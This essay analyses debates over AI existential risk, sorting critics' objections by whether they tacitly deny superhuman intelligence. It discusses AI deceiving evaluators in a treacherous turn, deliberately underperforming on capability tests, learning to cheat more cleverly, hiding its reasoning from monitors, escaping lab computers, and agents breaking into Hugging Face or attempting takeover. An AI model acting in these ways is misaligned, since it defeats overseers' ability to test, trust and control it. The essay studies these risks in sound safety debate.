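Pinker openly denies superhuman intelligence in some of his objections, but others are compatible with it. Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate in the autumn of 2026, and the two exchanged open letters instead. According to Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Pinker argues that pessimists treat intelligence as a single quantity of power, when any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others. Kevin Kelly makes much the same objection. Pinker adds that observation and experiment limit what any system can know, which is compatible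 with superhuman intelligence. A superintelligence might have to wait ten years to learn how a new drug affects people over ten years, however fast it thought.

Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that later models will be more intelligent still. He cites research in which a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI models' scores on a benchmark. This is good evidence that AI models' abilities tend to improve together, but weaker evidence about how AI compares with people, because every model could improve on that factor and still be worse than people at loading a dishwasher. Alexander expects further progress to raise even the weakest abilities above the human level, and he may be right, but the correlation doesn't show that this will happen.

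Pinker also objects that stories of doom confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate, according to a report in Chinese, IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*. He could say this about a machine of any ability, so this objection too is compatible with superhuman intelligence.

Some dismissals of AI risk don't tacitly deny superhuman intelligence, because they don't mention anything that an AI couldn't do. In Mounk's *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who has argued that something like artificial general intelligence may already exist, puts the risk of extinction from AI on a par with aliens landing tomorrow. He says people worry about it mainly because of science fiction. But unlike an alien landing, AI is something people are spending billions of dollars to bring about.

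### Objections that don't need a weaker machine

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts takes the possibility of superhuman AI for granted and looks for gaps in the rest of the argument. As Grace describes it, the usual argument assumes that such an AI would pursue goals, that those goals would probably be bad for us, and that the AI could take control of the future.

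Grace points out that "pursuing goals" can mean several things. A utility maximiser always does whatever it expects to score highest on a single measure of value. For many such measures it would want to control nearly everything, because energy and materials are useful for almost any project. Someone who wants everything to be red and someone who wants everything to be a cube could both be happy with a world of red cubes, but they might still fight over the energy needed to make the cubes.

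Other systems push towards an outcome without taking every opportunity to bring it about. Grace imagines AIs that try to make Walmart profitable much as a human manager would, by making plans and forecasting sales. They don't invent a technology for manipulating everybody's brains, because they weren't designed to behave that way.

This objection is compatible with the premise as long as the AI could find the extreme plan but doesn't pursue it. Another of Grace's examples is less helpful. She describes a machine that tidies a house by following a huge list of reflexes, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. This machine would never find a strange new way to tidy the house, but a machine that can't find new methods isn't a superintelligence, so its good behaviour is little evidence of how a superintelligence would behave. A better example would be an adviser that finds brilliant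 methods when asked and otherwise does nothing, although people could still misuse it.

Grace also doubts that companies will want utility maximisers. Employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who pursue the firm's success in unforeseen ways. If maximisers tend to cause damage, their owners will suffer some of it. She accepts that companies may still choose more goal-directed systems than is good for everyone, because other people will suffer the rest of the damage.

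Grace observes that people's values already differ, so an AI with slightly different values from ours might be no worse than a human stranger in charge. Yudkowsky has argued that leaving out a single human value, such as our dislike of boredom, could ruin the future. Grace replies that AI systems trained on pictures of faces almost never leave out the nose. The comparison is reassuring if an AI learns values as it learns faces, but not if training produces an AI that only pretends to share our values until it is free to act. Grace agrees that such an AI's real goals could be almost anything. Her objection is compatible with superhuman intelligence, but it becomes harder to rely on as AI becomes more capable, because a superintelligence would be especially good at pretending.

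She also questions how much intelligence contributes to power. Cegłowski makes a related argument. In MIRI's summary, a single genius working alone can't do much, because a civilisation's power comes from combining what many people know. MIRI replies that an AI wouldn't be alone, because anyone with enough hardware could run a village of Einsteins, and whatever one learned, the others would soon know.

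This is a good answer to the picture of the lone genius, but the village would still have no mines, ports or factories. How quickly it could acquire them would depend on what people would sell it, how fast machines can build other machines, and how governments responded. A critic could accept that the village was more intelligent than all of humanity and still expect it to need decades to become more powerful. That objection is about the speed of a takeover, and settling it would require evidence about economies and armies.

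| Objection | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Smarter than humans" means nothing (Kelly, and Pinker in part) | Open denial | It rejects the comparison claim outright. |
| Nobody knows whether superintelligence is possible (Newport) | Open denial | It disputes that anyone can build such a machine, now or perhaps ever. |
| General intelligence, as AI companies define it, is an arbitrary label (Prospect) | Open denial | It rejects the industry's concept, though a machine could be dangerous without the label. |
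| Nobody can be much better than the best humans at forecasting or persuasion | Open denial | It rejects the gap claim for those abilities and gives reasons. |
| A very superior mind might understand us as badly as we understand cats (Cegłowski) | Open denial, in part | It takes away one social ability and gives a reason, though a weak one. |
| We would notice its plans and switch it off | Tacit denial, unless the objector adds facts about hardware or monitoring | The machine would have to be bad at planning and concealment. |
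| It needs our work, so we would stay in control | Tacit denial | The machine would have to be unable to pay, trick or threaten people into working for it. |
| It couldn't persuade its guards | Tacit denial, if the objector gives no reason | The premise gives the machine superhuman social skills. |
| It would explain itself, and we would see through any lies | Tacit denial | The machine would have to be bad at deception. |
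| It needs our work, so it couldn't replace us immediately | Compatible | Mines and factories take time to build, however intelligent the builder. |
| We can decide not to build it | Compatible | It depends on what people do before the machine exists. |
| Intelligence doesn't always beat strength or numbers (Einstein's cat and the emus) | Compatible | The premise is about mental ability and doesn't promise victory. |
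| A truly intelligent agent would question a foolish goal (Müller and Cannon) | Compatible | It reads the premise as including moral insight that changes what the machine wants. |
| A superintelligence might not pursue goals relentlessly, or its goals might be close enough to ours (Grace) | Compatible | It concerns what the machine would want. |
| Greater intelligence might bring power only slowly (Grace) | Compatible | Power also depends on resources and on how other people respond. |

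## Is it fair to accuse critics of denying the premise?

Whether an objection tacitly denies the premise depends on what the premise includes. If defenders of the argument for risk add an ability to the premise whenever they need one, every objection will look like a denial. The policy writer Dean Ball, in his 2026 essay *2023*, about views he formed three years earlier, complains that some AI safety writers do this. He says they assume that a superintelligence could of course perform some feat, because "it's superintelligence", and conclude that governments must ban it.

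Ball thinks that "intelligence is neither omniscience nor omnipotence". He thinks an AI that wanted to take over the world would fail, even if its developers had put no special safeguards in place.

### What Ball accepts and what he disputes

Ball defines intelligence as the ability to extract patterns from data. The smarter of two observers finds patterns that fit the data better, or finds the same pattern from less data. People need far fewer examples than language models, but he knows of no law of physics that makes human learning the limit. He strongly suspects that people will build machines more intelligent than themselves within ten years. He therefore accepts the comparison claim and at least a modest version of the gap claim, but doubts that such a machine could do everything its critics fear.

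One of Ball's reasons is that intelligence isn't knowledge. He thinks Aristotle was more intelligent than he is, but that he would beat Aristotle in a biology exam. He also imagines Aristotle raising a baby who will grow up to have an IQ of 1,000, and doubts that the child would invent all of modern science, because most of it doesn't follow from first principles.

Ball also argues that the outcomes of some processes can't be calculated faster than the processes happen. Suppose a dry planet is about to acquire an atmosphere and rain. He thinks any calculation of exactly where its rivers and lakes will be in 50 years would take at least 50 years. The scientist Stephen Wolfram calls this computational irreducibility. People usually learn about complex systems by running experiments, which take time and money however clever the experimenter is.

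Other knowledge exists but isn't available to read. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC has secrets that can't legally be published, and know-how spread among so many employees that none of them has all of it. Taking over the world would require capital, hidden knowledge, dealings with unpredictable systems and a way past human oversight. Ball doesn't think any one of these requirements would stop an AI, but he is confident that the combination would.

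By the three-step test, Ball isn't tacitly denying the premise, because he gives independent reasons for thinking the machine would fail. TSMC is his best example. A machine can't simply deduce a company's secrets. It might steal or rediscover them, but that would take time and might expose the machine. The baby in ancient Greece is a weaker example, because an AI starts with much of what people have written and could run thousands of copies of itself, which would make it more like a large research institute than a child.

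Predicting the planet is too high a standard. A commenter on Ball's essay points out that people run the whole economy without being able to make such predictions, and even build EUV machines, the extremely complicated equipment that prints the finest patterns on computer chips. The commenter argues that Ball would have to show that AI will stall before it can do all the economically relevant work that people do. A good planner can also avoid relying on the unpredictable, just as a pinball player can avoid the most chaotic parts of the table.

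Ball makes a good case that a takeover would be slow. But he also says it would fail no matter how smart the AI was, and that claim requires obstacles that a patient AI couldn't overcome. He says he would change his mind and support a ban on AI development too if he believed an AI could go overnight from today's knowledge of molecular engineering to complete mastery of it.

### Is he ignoring superintelligence?

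People who worry about AI replied that a machine only needs to be better than people, not all-powerful, to defeat humanity. One of them compared AI to a tiger cub, whose owner should think about what it will be able to do in a year. Another agreed that Ball wasn't really thinking about superintelligence, but saw an underlying disagreement about how much even a superintelligence could achieve with its intelligence. On this view, the question is whether the steps to a catastrophe are implausibly difficult. The same person thought that killing everyone with a disease might be, but that persuading people or escaping from a laboratory's computers clearly wasn't.

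Ball's essay is better described as a dispute about results than as a tacit denial of the premise, since he says what he means by intelligence and expects machines to have more of it than people. He makes the opposite mistake of overstating the premise, because he spends much of the essay refuting omniscience, which the argument for risk doesn't require.

His other statements also show that he takes superintelligence seriously. In an interview with Robert Wiblin in December 2025, he said that some form of it was very likely to arrive in under 20 years. He announced in *That Untravell'd World* that he would join OpenAI in July 2026 to lead a team working on policy questions, including catastrophic risk. In September, Exame's *'É hora de encerrar a corrida da IA', diz executivo da OpenAI* (2026) reported his view that experts can't, or soon won't be able to, guarantee that the most advanced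 systems won't do dangerous and unpredictable things. He added that, almost by definition, it is very hard to predict what something smarter than you will do.

Ball's essay *The Silent Consensus*, adapted from a lecture he gave at Harvard in October 2026, describes a company whose AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts and allocate the capital better than people can, even people who use AI themselves. Human managers only slow the company down, so competition pushes them to give up control. If this happens everywhere, people could lose control of the economy without any machine rebelling or anyone wanting it. Ball detests this future, but finds it hard to describe how people will stay in charge "alongside vastly superhuman machine intelligence". He now makes a version of the accusation himself, saying that those who dismiss AI as a mere tool without genuine understanding hold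 "a position based mostly in denial of what AI can do".

Ball's earlier argument is compatible with his lecture, and he doesn't withdraw it there. A machine that had to seize power would need money, secrets and a way past its overseers. Owners afraid of falling behind their competitors would hand these things over.

### How the circle works

The reasoning that Ball complains about can be written as a short argument:

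1. Somebody could build a superintelligent machine.
2. A superintelligent machine could perform the feat that the scenario needs, such as inventing a new weapon overnight.
3. Somebody could therefore build a machine that performs the feat.

If "superintelligent" means "able to do whatever the scenario needs", the second line is true by definition, and a critic who denies it contradicts themselves. But anyone who asserts the first line is then assuming that such a machine is possible, which is what the argument was supposed to prove. If "superintelligent" means "much better than people at cognitive tasks", the progress of real machines can support the first line, but the second needs a separate argument for each feat. The argument fails when someone defends the first line with one meaning and the second line with the other.

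A locksmith who can open any lock could open a particular safe, but that doesn't show that such a locksmith exists. The best locksmith in the world does exist, but whether they could open that safe depends on its lock.

Suppose there is an 80% chance that somebody will build a machine much better than people at cognitive tasks, and a 25% chance that such a machine could perform the feat. If no lesser machine could perform it, the chance that somebody builds a machine that can is 0.8 × 0.25, or 20%. If the definition of superintelligence includes the feat, a superintelligence is certain to have the ability, but the chance that somebody builds one is still 20%. The mistake is to combine the 80% from the broader definition with the certainty from the narrower one, which gives 80% instead of 20%.

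Andrea Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, defines superintelligence as swarms of autonomous AI systems that are powerful enough to outcompete humanity "and which no human can control". Miotti runs ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a worldwide ban. His definition makes sense as a description of what he wants to prohibit, but it isn't evidence that such systems are possible. He mentions some evidence, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, but that incident shows that developers can lose control of agents for a while, which is much less than his definition requires.

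Vague quantities cause a similar problem. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Meta's AI chief, Alexander Wang, on the danger of a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field". A machine can think a thousand times as fast as a person, but nobody has said what it would mean to be a thousand times as smart at chemistry, so nobody can work out from the figure what the machine could do.

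Optimists can make the same circular argument. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025) examines the argument that we should accept more climate change in the short term to develop a superintelligence that will then solve it. The paper concludes that this doesn't justify substantial risks, because we don't have enough reason to believe we are close to building a machine that can solve such problems. People who ask how a superintelligence would defeat humanity have the same reason to ask how it would solve climate change.

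Bostrom's definition of superintelligence isn't circular, because it doesn't guarantee success. It is therefore fair to accuse critics of tacitly denying the premise if they assume that the machine would plan badly, but not if they doubt that good planning would be enough to take over the world.

### Replacing "intelligence" with "magic"

*The Futility of Intelligence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes a test for circular explanations. The reader replaces "intelligence" with "magic" in a sentence such as "Superhuman intelligence is able to use the internet to gain physical manipulators". If the new sentence conveys just as much about how the machine will gain the manipulators, the word "intelligence" explained nothing in the original.

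A commenter replied that "intelligent" explains things the way "fast" does. Saying that a cheetah won a race because it was fast rules out a head start and lazy opponents. Saying that General Lee won his battles because he was intelligent likewise rules out a larger army, better weapons and luck. Neither explanation describes the muscles or brain cells involved, but people rarely need that much detail.

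This is a good defence of the word, although it works better for the past than for predictions. We can call Lee intelligent because we know which battles he won and what forces he had. When someone predicts that an AI will get robots because it is intelligent, there is no success to explain yet, and the dispute is over whether it will succeed. The prediction would be much easier to assess if they said that the AI would earn money by writing software and pay a factory to build the robots. A critic could then ask whether the factory would check who was paying. MIRI's suggestion that an AI could hire people to act for it passes the test for the same reason.

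Another commenter describes what superintelligence without magic might look like. Suppose someone trying to stop a superintelligence trips over a rock at the crucial moment. The machine would have put a few trick rocks in the right places, because filling the landscape with them would be wasteful. A person who spent three months checking its explanation would find that it was all "common sense and keen observation". Such a machine could badly outwit people without doing anything they couldn't eventually understand.

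### Hanson's theory of betterness

The economist Robin Hanson made an earlier version of the complaint in *The Betterness Explosion* (2011). He asks readers to imagine someone who discovers a general theory of betterness and uses it to become healthier, richer and better organised, and also to improve the theory. After a few rounds, they are so good at business, politics and war that they can rule the world, so it seems very important that they be nice.

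Hanson expects readers to find this silly, because there is little reason to think that such a theory exists. He argues that people who fear an intelligence explosion use "intelligence" to mean little more than mental betterness. An intelligent thing has many useful abilities, and making it smarter means improving many of them, which is usually slow and difficult. He allows an exception for someone whom a drug has left hardly able to think. Taking the drug away will improve many abilities at once, but this only removes an obstacle.

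He doesn't deny that machines could greatly surpass people, and he accepts that the future may contain many creatures more mentally capable than we are and that progress towards them may speed up. He disputes the story in which one machine improves itself so quickly that it can take over the world within days or weeks. Defending the gap claim would therefore not answer his objection.

His argument depends on how closely different abilities are connected. *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, gives evidence that they are connected fairly closely. People's verbal and math scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test, correlate at 0.72. Grip strength in one hand correlates with grip strength in the other at 0.76, and nobody thinks the imperfect correlation makes strength a useless concept. GPT-4 also did better than GPT-3 on both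 parts of the SAT.

This is a serious problem for Hanson's claim that broad improvement is hard. Developers have improved many abilities at once by training larger models on more data, without a grand theory of intelligence. AI now also helps to build AI. According to *Is This the Singularity?*, Anthropic reported that its models wrote 80% of its new code in May 2026. But these gains have come over years, at several companies with enormous numbers of chips, so they don't yet confirm that a single machine could overtake everyone in a week. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) expects much faster gains within a year or two, as AI automates research on AI. If he is right, we will soon be able to test Hanson's remaining objection.

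### Danaher on hidden motives

Another criticism concerns evidence about a machine's goals. Developers could test an AI in a sealed simulation and release it only if it behaved well. Bostrom replies that an AI with bad goals might realise it was being tested and behave well until nobody could stop it, which he calls a treacherous turn. In his 2015 paper *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, the philosopher John Danaher compared this reply to an argument in the philosophy of religion.

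Some philosophers argue that a perfectly good and all-powerful God would allow suffering only if it was necessary for some greater good. In one famous example, a deer dies in agony in a forest fire and nobody ever knows. These philosophers argue that the deer's suffering seems pointless, so it probably is, and that this is evidence against God. Sceptical theists reply that human minds are too limited to draw this conclusion, because God may have reasons we can't grasp.

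Critics say this reply would undermine ordinary moral decisions. Suppose a sceptical theist finds an injured child tied to a tree. If terrible suffering may always serve a purpose beyond our understanding, the theist has no idea whether rescuing the child would do more good than harm. Danaher doesn't decide whether sceptical theists can escape this problem, but he thinks Bostrom may have a similar one. Bostrom won't infer that an AI is safe from the fact that it seems safe, just as sceptical theists won't infer that an event is bad from the fact that it seems bad.

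If good behaviour is never evidence of good aims, we also couldn't learn an AI's abilities from tests, since it might fail them on purpose. Danaher asks how we would know that a self-driving car, or the quiz-playing computer Watson, wasn't already biding its time. We also couldn't be sure that an AI's benefits were real in the long run, since they might be part of its plan.

Danaher sees two ways to respond. One is to treat these suspicions as absurd and give up or revise the idea of the treacherous turn. He compares the idea to David Hume's argument that past sunrises can't prove the sun will rise tomorrow, which people rightly ignore in daily life. The other is to take the suspicions seriously and shut down all AI research. He doesn't choose between them, but he asks what standard people should use when they claim something is possible for a superintelligence.

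The best reply is that good behaviour can be weak evidence without being worthless. Suppose we begin by thinking it equally likely that an AI is honest or deceptive. An honest AI passes every test, and the results of a deceptive one are independent of each other. After 20 passes, the probability that the AI is honest depends on how often a deceptive one would slip up:

| Chance that a deceptive AI fails each test | Probability that the AI is honest after 20 passes |
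|---|---|
| 30% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 55% |
| 0% | 50% |

The treacherous turn makes testing useless only for systems in the bottom row. Watson was far from that row, because nothing suggested that it could plan a deception. So we can trust tests of weak systems and trust them less as systems get better at deception. This doesn't require us to doubt everything, as Hume's argument would.

This reply doesn't fully deal with an AI that pretends to be weak, because it relies on developers knowing roughly which row they are in. They will probably see clumsy attempts at deception before skilful ones if the AI's ability grows gradually, but they may not if it jumps.

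The comparison with Hume also fails because the sun has no motive to mislead us. And there is now some evidence for suspecting AI of deception, whereas we have never seen the sun fail to rise. Christiano says that developers who penalise models for cheating sometimes find that the models learn to cheat more cleverly.

Some people reply that developers can read a model's reasoning instead of relying on its behaviour. This works only while the reasoning they read accurately shows how the model reaches its decisions. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns Of AI Risks, Calls For Slower Development* reports Jakub Pachocki's warning that more advanced systems could learn to manipulate what they reveal.

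It also doesn't follow that all AI research must stop. If tests lose their value as ability increases, it makes sense to stop before they become useless. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* similarly calls for limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and suggests that developers should go past the first threshold only if they can still monitor their models. This requires a reliable measure of ability. OpenAI favours perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. Danaher's problem would return if a model deliberately did badly on these measures.

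### Do the people who warn of disaster predict the unpredictable?

Critics can also accuse those who warn of AI risk of denying the premise. Kornetzke (2026), in *Morning Musings on AI Superintelligence*, shares many of the worries about AI but asks why a superintelligence would exterminate people even if it came to see them as a threat. It ought to have a huge range of strategies, including some we can't imagine. It could negotiate, deter us, make itself indispensable, or leave for the rest of the solar system, where there is far more matter and energy. Someone who says its plans are beyond human imagination, and then describes how it will kill everyone, also seems to deny its superiority.

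According to *Is This the Singularity?*, Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 that superhuman machines would force us to discard our old models of the world, and he also mentioned "the physical extinction of the human race". These claims are consistent, though they appear to have the same problem, because Vinge called extinction a possibility. We can say that one possible outcome is terrible without being able to predict what will happen.

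Anyone who calls extinction nearly certain needs more than the premise of superhuman intelligence. We can be confident that a chess champion will beat a novice without knowing the moves, but only because we know the champion is trying to win. If a machine is much more capable than we are and its goals conflict with ours, we can reasonably expect it to get its way. Whether that involves killing people depends on its goals and on the easiest way to achieve them.

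Kornetzke's alternatives could still be bad for people. A machine that manipulated people or made itself impossible to control would have taken power from them, even if it killed no one. A machine that moved into space could use the Earth's resources first. His objection is therefore stronger against predictions of extinction than against predictions that people will lose control.

Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* says that people should examine the actual pathways to catastrophe and the assumptions behind them. This is a reasonable demand, and people who refuse it can expect to be accused of appealing to magic. But if they answer with a detailed story, they will be told that it is unlikely, which will be true. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of happening given the ones before, the whole story has a chance of about 11%.

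A story can still show that a catastrophe is possible, and there may be many other routes to the same end. It does this best when it uses only abilities that people already have. The reader who replied to Ball defends the forecast *AI 2027* this way, since the takeover it describes relies on ordinary politics, industrial expansion and biological weapons. But defenders can't answer every objection with "it would find a way we can't imagine" and then treat one particular ending as settled.

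### Does the danger require superintelligence?

Some dangers don't depend on the premise. Ball, who rejects the usual stories of takeover, thinks that malicious people may use AI to cause catastrophes. A terrorist with a good enough AI assistant wouldn't need one that surpasses every scientist. Breakthrough Journal doubts that AI agents act on motives of their own, but accepts that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous.

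People could also gradually lose control to AI systems that are only somewhat better than them. In Shapira's interview *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*, the AI researcher Stephen Casper suggests that the ceiling on intelligence might not be very high. He is relatively unworried about a rogue superintelligence killing everyone, but he wants governments to restrain AI companies because he fears that a few of them will hold extremely powerful AI while the public grows weaker. The company in Ball's lecture would work much the same way if its AI systems were merely cheaper and slightly better than its managers.

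Even a violent takeover might not require superhuman intelligence. Christiano says that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that they lacked the ambition to take over completely and didn't treat people as obstacles. He thinks a swarm of AI models could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and might succeed. Such a swarm could rely on numbers and speed as much as on better judgement, though he also expects AI agents to become better than the best humans at almost everything.

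The size of the gap in ability still affects people's chances of recovering. If a machine is about as capable as a good team of hackers, its victims can detect some attacks, repair the damage and learn from it. If it is far better than everyone at deception and strategy, its first serious attack could leave people unable to recover. The view that humanity must get everything right on the first try therefore depends much more on the premise of superhuman intelligence than the view that AI is dangerous does.

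People who worry about AI sometimes answer doubts about superintelligence by saying that a weaker machine would be dangerous enough. That is a fair reply, but they then have to argue about the weaker machine, without assuming that no guard could resist it, that it would pass every test of its honesty, or that nobody would notice what it was doing.
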